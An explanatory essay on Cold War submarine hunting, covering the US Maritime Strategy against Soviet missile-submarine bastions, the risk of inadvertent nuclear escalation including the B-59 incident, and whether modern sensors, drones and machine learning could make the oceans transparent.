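The Soviets also bought naval secrets from a spy ring run by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist. Cote says that the ring's information showed Moscow how vulnerable Soviet missile submarines were, and that this explained why Soviet exercises in the late 1970s turned towards protecting them. He says the Navy broke the ring in 1981, which seems too early, because the FBI did not arrest Walker until 1985.

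Walker's effect is hard to judge. Soviet commanders already knew from their own operations that American submarines were quieter. Dismukes adds that from 1970 successive heads of the US Navy had given them reason to think the navy intended to attack their missile submarines. Walker's material may have shown them the scale of a problem they already knew about.

### How American intelligence missed the bastions

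For most of the Cold War, the Office of Naval Intelligence expected Soviet submarines to enter the Atlantic in large numbers and attack convoys, as German submarines had in both world wars. The evidence for this was poor. Many Soviet submarines carried few torpedoes, and their crews did not train to attack defended convoys. The Soviet navy never held a large exercise for such a campaign.

Researchers who read Soviet military writing came closer to the truth. Robert Herrick argued in 1968 that Soviet naval strategy was essentially defensive. In the early 1970s, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation working for the US Navy, concluded that the Soviets were holding their missile submarines in reserve and using the fleet to protect them. A 1974 national intelligence estimate correctly ranked attacks on shipping as a secondary Soviet mission but did not mention the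 bastions.

Naval intelligence accepted the idea only after a breakthrough in 1980 and 1981, about eight years after the first bastions. Ford and Rosenberg write that the new information came mostly from intercepted signals, with some from human sources at senior levels of the Soviet leadership. The details are still secret. Admiral Thomas Hayward, then head of the Navy, at first refused to believe the briefing.

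Dismukes has a stake in this story, because he directed the analysts whose work the Navy had dismissed. But Richard Haver, a former deputy director of naval intelligence, confirmed his account in 2007, saying that "frankly, the system ignored them". Dismukes suggests that the mistake also distorted spending. The Navy put billions of dollars into about fifty Perry-class frigates, and it might have spent that money better on other missions.

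The Navy had reasons to go on believing in the threat to convoys. Defending the Atlantic reassured NATO allies and won support from the US Army and Air Force, which needed the sea route to Europe. The Navy could also defend its budget more easily if the Soviet navy threatened the Atlantic than if it stayed in home waters.

### The Maritime Strategy

The Navy's new plan for a war with the Soviet Union became known as the Maritime Strategy. Officers and intelligence analysts developed it in secret in the early 1980s. From 1982, they tested it in war games in which intelligence specialists played the Soviet side. Admiral James Watkins, Hayward's successor, set it out publicly in the naval journal *Proceedings* in January 1986.

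American policy was inconsistent before the Maritime Strategy. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the Navy from 1970 to 1974, avoided planning offensive operations in the waters where Soviet missile submarines patrolled. But according to Cote, most elements of a forward campaign were in place by the late 1970s. The Maritime Strategy then made attacks on missile submarines an explicit mission, to begin during a conventional war.

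Under the plan Ford and Rosenberg describe, American attack submarines would enter the bastions and sink as many missile submarines as possible. Aircraft carriers would strike Soviet targets from the north. Both threats would keep the Soviet fleet close to home, away from the convoys carrying troops and supplies to Europe.

Sinking the submarines was also supposed to help end the war. American analysts believed that Soviet commanders would constantly measure the nuclear balance, even during conventional fighting, so each lost submarine would shift the balance against Moscow and give it another reason to stop before anyone used nuclear weapons. Critics immediately replied that the campaign could itself cause a nuclear war.

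The strategy therefore combined damage limitation and bargaining pressure with an ordinary military aim, protecting convoys. Dismukes finds a contradiction in Watkins's account of it. Watkins wrote that threatening Soviet missile submarines would force Soviet submarines to retreat into bastions, which would stop them from attacking shipping. But he also described protecting those bastions as a critical Soviet mission. The Soviets had already been doing this for more than a dozen years, so an American plan could hardly force them to start.

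The Navy rehearsed the campaign with publicised surges of attack submarines towards Soviet waters, and its crews reportedly practised sinking missile submarines under the polar ice. Ford and Rosenberg acknowledge that this could have been partly a bluff. Even if no president would have approved the attacks, the exercises might still have persuaded the Soviets to keep their best ships in the north.

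Some critics dismissed the strategy as an excuse for a larger fleet. Ford and Rosenberg point out that the Navy had developed it in secret, so it could not influence public opinion. They also cite Admiral William Small, who recalled resistance from the Navy secretary's office because a defensive Soviet fleet weakened the case for the 600 ships it wanted. Their article came out of an official study by naval intelligence reservists, so its high praise for naval intelligence deserves some caution.

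*The Evolution of the U.S. Navy's Maritime Strategy, 1977–1986* (Hattendorf, 2003) is the most detailed account from close to the events. Hattendorf wrote it as a secret study between 1986 and 1989, using interviews and working papers, some of which have since disappeared. The Navy declassified it in 1998. Hattendorf does not regard it as a definitive history, and says historians still need to compare what the Americans believed with Soviet evidence.

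### Soviet efforts against Western submarines and SOSUS

The Soviets wanted to hunt missile submarines too. Ford and Rosenberg describe destroying Western boats before they could fire as the Soviet navy's most critical defensive task. To find them, the navy deployed a limited number of hydrophone arrays, along with radio listening stations, intelligence ships, aircraft and satellites. Soviet scientists also studied ways to detect submarines without sound.

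The results seem to have been poor. American analysts wrote in the 1982 estimate that the Soviets could not find American missile submarines in the open ocean, or follow one they happened to detect. The longer-range Trident missile made the search even harder in the 1980s. In open water, doubling a missile's range roughly quadruples the area where its submarine can hide within range of a given target.

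Attack submarines that waited outside a base did not have to search the ocean for their targets. In the summer of 1983, Soviet attack submarines operated near the American missile submarine bases at Kings Bay in Georgia and Puget Sound in Washington State, while Soviet missile submarines patrolled off both American coasts in unprecedented numbers. Ford and Rosenberg explain the deployment as a response to new American missiles in Europe. They do not report that any Soviet submarine trailed an American missile submarine out of port.

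Most of this evidence comes from American intelligence officers assessing their opponent. They had good sources, but an undetected Soviet success would not appear in their reports. The Soviet navy's own patrol records would be a much better test.

There is even less public evidence about action against SOSUS itself. The network looked vulnerable, since its cables lay in fixed positions and came ashore at permanent stations. According to unclassified descriptions, by 1981 it had 36 installations, in places as far apart as Norway and Diego Garcia. If the United States could reach Soviet cables on the seabed, the Soviets might have been able to reach American ones. A US naval intelligence unit studied Soviet "underwater reconnaissance programs", but its findings remain secret. The public evidence doesn't show whether the Soviets ever tried to cut or tap the cables, or whether they had a serious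 plan to do so.

The US Navy tried to keep the capabilities of SOSUS hidden. Aircraft and ships following up a SOSUS report used only passive sensors, which emit no sound, and crews often trained against friendly or neutral vessels. The documented Soviet responses made SOSUS less effective without physically interfering with it. Longer-range missiles let submarines stay on the Soviet side of its barriers, and quieter machinery made them harder to detect.

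### How much the Americans could track

Long and Green make the boldest claim for American success. They argue that American intelligence for finding nuclear weapons, including submarines at sea, was "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed". They add that a disarming strike needs more than good intelligence, and they take no position on whether one would have worked at any particular time.

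They rely largely on Cote, a book by Ford and Rosenberg, the espionage history *Blind Man's Bluff* and officials' recollections for their evidence on submarines. Their most striking witness, Admiral David Jeremiah, commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s. He recalled that his staff could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were, and that an American attack submarine was with those at sea. Ford and Rosenberg quote the same recollection, from an interview recorded in 2000, so the two works do not confirm each other on this point. His account also covers only the Pacific.

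His account is plausible for peacetime. According to Cote, the Soviets had about 65 missile submarines and kept 80 to 90 percent of them in port, which would leave roughly 7 to 13 at sea. The US Navy was building towards 100 attack submarines and kept about 20 percent of its boats forward. With 100 boats, it would have had about 20 forward, enough to trail 13 missile submarines, though some of the 20 would have had other work.

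In a crisis, by contrast, if half of the Soviet boats had put to sea, American submarines would have had more than 30 to follow. They might have caught many of them if they had reached the Soviet ports first. If they had arrived late, they would have had to search the Barents Sea, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Arctic. Almost all published assessments in the 1980s were pessimistic about that search. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1983 that nobody could covertly trail an entire fleet for long.

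Ross accepts the main finding of Long and Green's article but expects defenders of the older view to complain about how often it uses words such as "surely", "likely" and "could have". The complaint is fair for parts of the submarine section. For example, Long and Green write that the tapped cables "surely" contributed a great deal to tracking, while acknowledging that most of what signals intelligence contributed is still classified. Ross also goes further than they do, concluding that a lack of intelligence is no obstacle to a first strike.

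The claim is strongest for the Atlantic before the mid-1970s, when noisy Soviet submarines had to pass known barriers and the detections left a detailed technical record. For the bastions in the 1980s, it relies much more on the recollections of American officers. They may well be right about peacetime trailing, but no war tested whether the US Navy could have found most of the fleet after it had dispersed.

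### Effects on Soviet spending and deployments

Soviet forces changed a good deal during these years. It is much harder to show that the American hunt caused the changes.

| Soviet change | What the record shows | How the American hunt might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-range missiles | Delta submarines carried them from 1973 | Boats could avoid SOSUS and the Atlantic barriers |
| Missile submarines kept near home | Most of the fleet took on the job of defending them | Moscow feared American attack submarines |
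| Different exercises | After 1975 they concentrated on finding enemy submarines and protecting Soviet ones | Operational experience and Walker's reports revealed the danger |
| Quieter attack submarines | Victor III appeared in 1978 and Akula in the mid-1980s | The Soviets learned how easily the Americans could detect them |

Cote sees Soviet behaviour as evidence that the threat was real, because the Soviets acted as though Western sceptics were wrong. He admits that there is little documentation of their reasons. An American analyst who sees a fleet guarding its missile submarines can infer that its commanders fear for them, but not how much, or what they would have done otherwise.

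The longer-range missiles have other explanations. The United States built Trident even though its analysts thought the Soviets could not find American submarines in the open ocean. Longer range is useful as insurance and lets a submarine spend more of its patrol within reach of its targets. The Soviet fleet had also been preparing to defend the homeland against American carriers long before it had bastions. Holding missiles back for the later stages of a war would have required some protection for the submarines carrying them, even if the American submarine force had been weaker.

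The American campaign probably increased the number of ships and submarines that the Soviets assigned to guard their missile submarines. The Soviets knew from experience that American submarines could trail theirs, and only a serious underwater threat would justify using so many of their best attack submarines as escorts. But this effect began in the 1970s, so the Maritime Strategy of the 1980s cannot have started it, though it may have reinforced it.

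The evidence that the campaign raised Soviet spending is weaker. The Soviets paid for quieter submarines, but those submarines were useful for many other missions, and keeping the fleet in home waters might even have saved money on distant operations. Without Soviet planning and budget records, nobody can say how much the campaign added to Soviet spending. John Lehman, Reagan's Navy secretary, and Rear Admiral Sumner Shapiro, a former director of naval intelligence, both helped to create the strategy. Lehman later credited the Navy with a major role in winning the Cold War, and Shapiro said that the strategy had helped to end it.

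The effect on American spending is easier to trace. The Soviet move into the bastions was one reason the Navy wanted 100 attack submarines, and it shaped the *Seawolf*, an expensive new design with a large supply of torpedoes for fighting alone in northern waters. The Navy could also overreact. In 1970 the Soviets surprised it with the Alfa, an attack submarine that could reach 45 knots. The Navy's rule of thumb was that a torpedo must be 50 per cent faster than its target, so it needed one that could travel at nearly 70 knots to catch an Alfa. The Americans invested heavily in faster and deeper-diving torpedoes, but the Soviets deployed only six Alfas before cancelling the programme.

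## How hunting missile submarines could start a nuclear war

Critics of the Maritime Strategy feared that sinking missile submarines with conventional torpedoes could lead to a nuclear war that nobody had chosen. This would be inadvertent escalation, which results from a deliberate act but is not intended or foreseen by those who carry it out. It differs from an accident such as a mistaken launch, because everyone involved may be following their orders correctly. The American political scientist Barry Posen did much to develop the idea. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) argues that conventional fighting on land, at sea or in the air can cause such escalation by putting pressure on an enemy's nuclear forces.

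He had made the argument ten years earlier about NATO's northern flank, the area around Norway. The Soviet Northern Fleet kept its missile submarines nearby, on the Kola Peninsula. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a large conventional war could push leaders into choices they did not want unless both superpowers recognised the danger in advance. Applied to missile submarines, the argument has four steps:

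1. During a conventional war, one side sinks some of the other's missile submarines, either on purpose or while hunting different submarines.
2. The owner cannot tell whether the losses are a by-product of the naval war or the start of an attempt to disarm it.
3. Its retaliatory force shrinks, and it expects to lose more.
4. It sends its remaining boats to sea, gives commanders more freedom to fire, or uses nuclear weapons before it loses them.

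### The evidence for each step

The first step is the best documented. The U.S. Navy's *Maritime Strategy Question and Answer Book* states that the Navy planned an aggressive campaign against all Soviet submarines, including those with ballistic missiles. *Provocative Plans* (Ball 1991), a study of American naval strategy in the north Pacific, quotes a vice admiral who told Congress in 1977 that submarines were "all fair game" in a conventional war, and Navy Secretary Lehman, who said in 1985 that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war".

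A navy that fought attack submarines inside the bastions would probably have sunk some missile submarines too, even under orders to spare them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Attacking the Soviet Sea Based Deterrent* (Tom Stefanick, 1986) cites testimony by Vice Admiral Lee Baggett that American crews could not reliably tell the two types apart in combat. Baggett expected this to get harder as Soviet boats grew quieter.

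It is less clear how many it could have sunk. Stefanick considered 20 American submarines searching 800,000 square nautical miles of the Soviet Arctic shelf at 20 knots. He calculated that they would need about nine weeks to have a 95% chance of detecting a given target in poor listening conditions, and about two days in very good ones.

The standard formula for a random search explains the difference. A submarine that can hear a target *r* miles away on either side sweeps a strip 2*r* miles wide, so *n* submarines moving at *v* knots cover 2*rvn* square miles an hour. For a 95% chance of detection, they must cover about three times the region's area. If *r* is 2 miles, 20 submarines at 20 knots cover 1,600 square miles an hour and need about 1,500 hours, or nine weeks. If *r* is 50 miles, they need about 60 hours. Stefanick thought a real search might take about a month because conditions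 would vary. But submarines normally search at less than 10 knots, which would at least double these times, and he left out Soviet mines, decoys and escorts.

The evidence for the second step is better on the equipment than on what Soviet leaders would have thought. A missile submarine on patrol avoids transmitting, so its headquarters might not know for some time that it had sunk. Stefanick suggested that the Soviets could require periodic radio messages or fit a buoy that floated up and raised the alarm. But a submarine under the ice would have to break through it or find open water to transmit, and a buoy would probably not work there.

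The U.S. Navy expected Soviet submarine losses to come gradually, so they would not look like preparation for an American first strike. This is hard to reconcile with Lehman's five minutes. A slow campaign would look less like a first strike, but Moscow still could not know when it would stop. Ball also noted that American forces would want to destroy the Soviet ocean-surveillance network because it could guide attacks on their ships. The same network helped give Moscow strategic warning, so Soviet leaders might lose submarines and some of their warning at the same time.

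The third step depends partly on how many warheads the submarines carried. In 1986 the Soviet Union had 62 missile submarines, which carried about a quarter of its strategic warheads. If the Americans had somehow sunk all of them, most of the Soviet arsenal would have remained on land. This makes a desperate launch less likely, although Soviet leaders may have considered the missiles on land less secure than American analysts did.

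Smaller missile submarine fleets are in more danger. *Nonnuclear Warfare* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1987) says that China, France and the United Kingdom had the most to fear from conventional anti-submarine attacks because each had only a few missile submarines. Ball saw a similar problem in the proposed treaty to halve American and Soviet strategic forces. In the Pacific, the United States had 28 attack submarines to hunt 26 Soviet missile submarines. He estimated that the treaty might leave the Soviets with seven there, or one for every four American attack submarines, and that only one of the seven would normally be at sea. An arms-control agreement could therefore make a second-strike force easier to destroy if it cut missile submarines but not attack submarines.

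The last step is mostly conjecture. Sending more boats to sea would be an obvious precaution, and Stefanick thought the Soviets could get well over half of their missile submarines out of port within a few days. Nobody has shown that Moscow would have given submarine captains authority to launch. Ball feared that Soviet leaders would have to decide whether to fire their submarine missiles before losing them, and would then most likely fire their land-based missiles too. Stefanick found this improbable, because a launch against the United States would invite nuclear strikes on Soviet territory. Both men reasoned from what the weapons could do and what a leader might want, rather than from a Soviet order to escalate if submarines were lost.

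Stefanick thought the Soviets were more likely to use a nuclear depth charge against an American attack submarine. Echoes in shallow water make it hard for torpedoes to follow a target, but a nuclear weapon does not need to land close. The explosion would be far from any city, and Soviet leaders might hope it would not widen the war. Posen feared another limited use, in which Moscow fired a nuclear weapon to warn the Americans to back off.

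A submarine captain might also use nuclear weapons without waiting for orders. Attack submarines on both sides carried nuclear anti-submarine weapons, and Ball notes that they might be in contact with headquarters only once every twelve hours. He imagines a captain using these weapons because he has run out of conventional torpedoes or sees no other way to escape. He also infers from incidents in the 1960s and 1970s that American captains had authority to use them if their boats were in danger, but he offers little direct evidence.

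The Americans could have been the first to use nuclear weapons at sea for a different reason. Captain Linton Brooks, a prominent defender of the Maritime Strategy, wrote with Franklin Miller in 1988 that ships almost certainly needed nuclear anti-aircraft missiles to stop a raid by nuclear-armed Soviet aircraft. Ball replied that a ship's crew could not know whether the approaching missiles were nuclear or conventional. If they mistook conventional missiles for nuclear ones and defended themselves with nuclear weapons, they would start a nuclear war at sea.

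### Leverage over Moscow

Defenders of the strategy had considered these dangers. In 1986, Brooks shared the Navy's expectation that a worsening nuclear balance would press Moscow to end the war. He also expected Moscow to decide whether to use nuclear weapons mainly on the basis of the fighting in Europe, where it had the most at stake. The U.S. Navy held that escalation would not help Moscow, because the Soviet nuclear force would be shrinking while American ships with nuclear weapons gathered around the Soviet Union.

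They also considered a nuclear war that NATO might start itself. In Filipoff's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*, a collection of interviews with participants, the former submarine officer John Hanley recalls that General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in Europe, expected to need tactical nuclear weapons after about three days of combat. Hanley worked for the Strategic Studies Group, a small team of officers at the Naval War College that helped develop the strategy. The group hoped that attacks on the Soviet flanks would draw forces away from central Europe, so that Rogers could wait longer before using tactical nuclear weapons. Its members also believed that sinking missile submarines would make the Soviets more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

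This argument is serious because the rest of the war would still have been dangerous without the submarine campaign. The political scientist John Mearsheimer nevertheless doubted that naval operations could do much to deter or stop a war in Europe. He thought deterrence depended on denying the Soviet army a quick victory on land, and he wanted to spend more of the money on land forces. Stefanick agreed that losing some submarines was unlikely to make Soviet leaders halt an army that was advancing through West Germany.

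Stefanick's main objection was that the strategy relied on two assumptions that were hard to reconcile. The Soviets had to value their missile submarines enough that losing some would make them give up their war aims, but not enough to use nuclear weapons to protect the rest. Both could be true, since a frightened government might prefer to negotiate, but the Americans had no way to make the losses frightening enough to bring that about while ruling out nuclear use. Either response also depended on the Soviets learning of their losses, which the secrecy of submarine patrols made uncertain.

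James Tritten, who had defended the option of sinking missile submarines, thought escalation unlikely. In *Withholding & Attacking SSBNs* ("withholding" here means keeping one's own missiles in reserve), Tritten (1988) opposed making American commanders seek special authorisation before attacking missile submarines once a war had begun. He thought every submarine sunk would leave the Soviets with fewer warheads to use or threaten to use, and that no government was likely to start a nuclear war over losses at sea.

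He supported this by citing Soviet writers, who treated Western missile submarines as targets in a conventional war and showed no fear that sinking them would bring a nuclear response. Their work is evidence of how they expected the West to respond, but much weaker evidence of how Moscow would have responded to losing its own submarines.

Tritten also disputed the common belief that the Soviets planned to hold their submarine missiles back as a final reserve. He found no direct evidence for this in Soviet military writing and doubted that the army-dominated Soviet leadership would trust the navy with its last weapons. Dismukes and his colleagues had concluded the opposite from similar literature. If Tritten was right, the Soviets had less reason to escalate to protect these submarines, but the Americans would also have gained less leverage by threatening them.

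Tritten did accept that location mattered. A government might tolerate the loss of a submarine on the high seas but react more strongly to an attack close to shore, especially in waters it treated as its own, such as the White Sea. The Maritime Strategy would have taken American submarines towards the places where he expected the strongest reactions.

### Barriers and early deployment

Posen and Stefanick preferred barriers farther south, such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. In Filipoff's *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen argues that the mere existence of American attack submarines would have kept the best Soviet boats at home, since Moscow could never be sure the Americans would stay out of the bastions. He would have held an attack on the bastions in reserve. American submarines at a barrier would seldom meet missile submarines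 that stayed in the bastions, so their crews would rarely have to tell them from attack submarines.

The Navy answered that a defensive line would encourage Soviet submarines to come out in large numbers and would mean abandoning Norway. Stefanick doubted that carriers could arrive in time to save Norway, because the Navy might need weeks or months to clear the way. He suggested flying more fighters to bases in southern Norway. He also worried that a threat to the Kola Peninsula would upset Norway's policy of reassuring Moscow. Posen, however, remembered the Norwegians being so pleased to hear the Americans were coming that they asked few questions.

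The forward plan also depended on moving early. Stefanick estimated that submarines leaving the American east coast would need at least five days to reach Soviet waters. If the Soviets saw them leave, they could disperse their missile submarines into the Arctic several days before the Americans arrived. Admiral Watkins told Congress that the Navy hoped to send its Pacific attack submarines forward some 10 to 30 days before a conflict. But Ball observed that Soviet leaders might not have decided whether to fight by then.

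A president might therefore have had to send the submarines during a crisis, just when he was trying to calm it. Posen feared that the Navy would press him to do so because Soviet missile submarines were easier to trail as they left port. Ending the threat would also have been hard once the American submarines had arrived. The Navy wanted Moscow to be unsure how many there were and to assume the worst, so Moscow might not have believed a promise to withdraw them.

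### B-59 and the submarine hunt of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis offers a partial test of these fears. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic and dropped small practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals a few days earlier, but Soviet submariners later said it had never reached them.

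B-59 was one of four Foxtrot-class diesel-electric submarines heading to Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo alongside its conventional ones. The American crews did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. After a long pursuit, B-59's batteries were running down, the heat on board was severe and the crew could not reach Moscow by radio.

The surviving accounts disagree about what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's version, Savitsky calmed down after speaking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and then surfaced the boat.

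In a 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the danger at a different moment, after B-59 had surfaced. He said American aircraft flew low over the submarine, dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired close by. He thought a captain could easily have taken this for an attack, dived and fired back. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four boats, doubted that Savitsky had come close to using the nuclear torpedo.

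The officers also gave conflicting accounts of their orders. Some said that only Moscow could authorise use of the nuclear torpedo. Others remembered a senior officer telling them before they sailed that they could use it if an attack holed the submarine. The popular story that Arkhipov alone refused to agree in a vote of three officers goes beyond what Orlov described. The men made all of these memories public more than thirty years later, so it is safest to conclude that a launch was possible, without claiming to know how close it came.

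The incident supports parts of the argument about inadvertent escalation. The Americans meant to send a limited signal, but the men receiving it may have thought they were under attack. They had a nuclear weapon on board, poor communications and little time to think. The Americans had judged the risk without knowing about the weapon.

But B-59 was hunting ships, and its loss would not have reduced the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate against American cities. Soviet leaders would not have had to fear that they were being disarmed, so the incident cannot show how they would have reacted to losing missile submarines.

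The Americans were also not trying to sink B-59, and its captain could surface without losing his boat. A diesel submarine had to come up eventually to recharge its batteries, while a nuclear submarine could stay down and try to escape. In a war, the nuclear submarine's captain would have faced torpedoes and had no safe way to surrender. That could have made him more willing than Savitsky to use a nuclear weapon, although a Soviet captain in the 1980s might also have been under tighter control.

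### Plans that nobody carried out

The US Navy prepared for its campaign much more thoroughly than most critics could have known. In Filipoff's series, Hanley recalls that he worked out a timeline of Soviet missile-submarine losses for a scheme his group tested in war games. He also helped the Atlantic submarine command change its war plans. The Atlantic submarine force later held unannounced exercises in which all its boats had to be ready to deploy within three days.

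These records are good evidence that the Navy could have begun the campaign and that many officers expected to, but they reveal little about how the Soviets would have reacted. The American intelligence specialists who played the Soviet side in the war games knew Soviet doctrine well, but they could not reproduce the fear of a government that was losing part of its deterrent. If they expected Moscow to respond cautiously to such losses, their games would tend to produce that result.

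Retired Rear Admiral Michael McDevitt, who also served in the Strategic Studies Group, now calls the strategy "incredibly risky". In Filipoff's series, he said he doubts the president would have allowed attacks on missile submarines, because they might have led to nuclear war. McDevitt may be right, but the president would probably have had to decide on the early deployment before deciding on the attacks. He could have sent the submarines forward as a precaution, intending to control them closely, and then found that they were already fighting.

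Soviet behaviour can also be read as supporting either side of the debate. Hanley cites Mikhail Gorbachev's later push for naval arms control to stop such operations as evidence that the exercises worked. This suggests the exercises worried Moscow, but a government can object to a threat in peacetime without being ready to surrender or escalate in war. Dismukes points to a reported test in August 1991, in which a Soviet submarine fired all 16 of its missiles in less than four minutes. He thinks it showed that a boat under attack could launch before it sank. The test would be evidence that the crew could do this, but not that Moscow would have ordered it. Posen told Filipoff that he knew of no deep study of Soviet archives that would settle whether the strategy deterred anyone, and he was glad that "we never ran the experiment".

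Participants disagree less about repeating the campaign today. Dismukes thinks the campaign made some sense when the Soviet army threatened Western Europe, but would not make sense now that the United States and its allies are stronger in conventional forces, especially at sea. Sinking every Russian missile submarine would still leave Russia enough missiles on land to destroy the United States. He expects Russia would respond with nuclear anti-submarine weapons, which the United States no longer has. Even so, a Navy spokesman said in 2018 that American submarines would deny Russia the use of its bastions in a war.

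The dangers Posen described around Norway also remain. *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, traces inadvertent escalation to fear about an opponent's intentions, the nature of military organisations, poor information and the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces. It finds evidence of all four in Russia and warns that NATO's expansion has brought the alliance closer to the Kola Peninsula. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, also considers the risk particularly high in northern Europe.

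Posen concludes from the 1980s debate that civilian leaders should examine conventional war plans themselves before a crisis, because a plan that looks sensible to a submarine commander may threaten the nuclear forces the president most wants to leave alone. He believes civilians seldom did this during the Cold War and probably do not do it now.

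## Whether missile submarines can still hide

The campaign Posen feared is possible only if a navy can find missile submarines. According to several recent predictions, cheap sensors, underwater drones, satellites and machine learning will make the oceans "transparent", leaving submarines nowhere to hide. A September 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggested that this could happen by the 2030s. The Guardian's *Billion-dollar coffins?* (2025) raised the same worry about the nuclear-powered submarines that Australia plans to acquire.

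In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues reasoned from first principles about the next 30 years or so and warned that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". The Australian National University's summary of their work, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), says the advantages missile submarines now have are "likely to evaporate".

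BASIC, a British research group on nuclear policy, traces such fears to the 1970s and 1980s, but it also thinks governments too readily assume that missile submarines are invulnerable. Cote (2019) judged the latest fears unfounded, "at least from a US perspective".

To disarm a fleet at sea, an attacker would have to detect its submarines, tell them apart from other vessels and decoys, follow each one continuously, and attack nearly all of them at about the same time. Most of the new technology helps with detection, and the later steps are harder.

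### Detecting a quiet boat

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) returned to the subject almost forty years after his study of the Soviet fleet. He expects sound to remain the main way of finding submarines, but they have become very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

He cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a gap about 250 km wide through which Chinese submarines can reach the Pacific. It estimated that an American array towed behind a ship would detect a slow Chinese submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at 3 to 49 km. A large seabed array like those of SOSUS would detect the slow submarine at 5 to 63 km. The estimates vary so widely because ocean conditions vary. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, for example, background noise can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

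Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a boat that makes almost no noise. But the target can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the target, which gives it time to leave.

Other sensors have their own limits:

- Magnetic detectors sense a submarine's steel hull at about 1 km. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so a detector would have to be 216 times as sensitive to work at 6 km, the range claimed for some new quantum devices.
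- A satellite could fire a laser into the sea and look for reflections. It travels about 7 km a second, so it would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine ten metres wide three times. Clouds would block the laser, and they cover between half and nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait.
- Satellite radar works through cloud and can sometimes pick up the effects of a submarine's wake on the surface. Chinese simulations suggest that the chance drops sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep.

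More sensitive equipment also produces more false alarms. Suppose a network classifies a million signals an hour and wrongly identifies one in every 100,000 as a submarine. It will raise 240 false alarms a day in a search for perhaps five real submarines.

A few false alarms only slow a search. A searcher that meets one every ten hours of searching and spends five hours ruling it out takes 50% longer. They do more harm to tracking, because software can join several false alarms into the path of a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power.

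### How many searchers it would take

The random-search formula that explained Stefanick's figures for the Soviet Arctic also gives the number of searchers needed for a 95% chance of finding a given submarine. With an area *A*, a detection range *r*, a search speed *v* and a search time *t*, it is

*N* = 3*A* / (2*rvt*).

Stefanick puts the likely patrol areas of Russia and China at about 3 million square kilometres each, and those of the United States at roughly ten times that. The table gives the number of searchers needed to find a boat within 30 days at 10 km an hour.

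| Detection range | 3 million km² | 30 million km² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 625 | 6,250 |
| 10 km | 63 | 625 |
| 50 km | 13 | 125 |

The number of searchers needed is proportional to the search area and inversely proportional to the range at which each can detect a submarine. In 2022, the US Navy had 50 attack submarines to cover all their missions worldwide.

In Stefanick's example, ten American attack submarines with a detection range of 10 km search one of the smaller areas for five missile submarines. They would need about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding any given missile submarine. The chance of having found all five would be about 10% after 60 days and still only 77% after 180.

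These figures favour the attacker because they leave out false alarms and anything the defender might do to stop the search. But they also depend heavily on the 10 km range, which Stefanick chose from near the low end of the Chinese estimates because the patrol areas are mostly shallower than the strait. At 50 km, the 180 days would fall to about 36.

Range has an even greater effect on the number of fixed sensors needed, because each sensor covers a circle whose area grows with the square of its range. Watching all of a 3-million-square-kilometre area at once would take at least 9,500 sensors with a range of 10 km, or about 950,000 with a range of 1 km.

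### Following all of them

An attacker that finds missile submarines one by one must keep tracking each one until it has found them all. Passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so a trailing submarine has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. It therefore needs to be quieter than its target and able to move faster without being heard. American submarines had both advantages over most Soviet boats. Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain them over Russian and Chinese boats.

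Underwater drones are cheaper than submarines but have much less endurance. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy in China estimated that a large drone with an improved power source could run for about 30 hours at 19 km an hour, covering 560 km, or about 12 days at 9.3 km an hour, covering 2,780 km, before running out of energy.

Drones could follow a submarine in relays, but each would have to use sound to tell the next where the submarine was. A signal loud enough to travel far would also warn the submarine. In O'Connor (2026), *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution points to "basic problems of physics" that limit how far, how fast and how much a drone can communicate. Stefanick calculates that if drones could signal over 10 km, a relay across 10 million square kilometres would need about 100,000 of them in position at all times,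 or 25,000 if the range doubled. The US Navy's large Orca drone is about five years late.

An attacker could avoid having to search for submarines by trailing each one from port, where satellites can see it leave. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy had to follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol because it could not count on finding them once a crisis began. Stefanick agrees that trailing would be the most plausible method. It would tie up a large share of the attack submarines throughout the crisis, and the defender would know where to look for them.

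### What machine learning adds

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only incrementally. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also describes the seas as "far from transparent", at least for now.

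Machine learning can help sonar pick a faint pattern out of noise, but only if the sound reaches the microphone. Suppose it let a sonar recognise a signal half as strong as before. Where sound spreads in all directions, the detection range would grow by about 41%, and the number of searchers needed would fall by about 29%. Where the sea confines sound to a flat layer, the range could double and the number of searchers could halve. Those gains would be valuable, but the attacker would still need a very large force.

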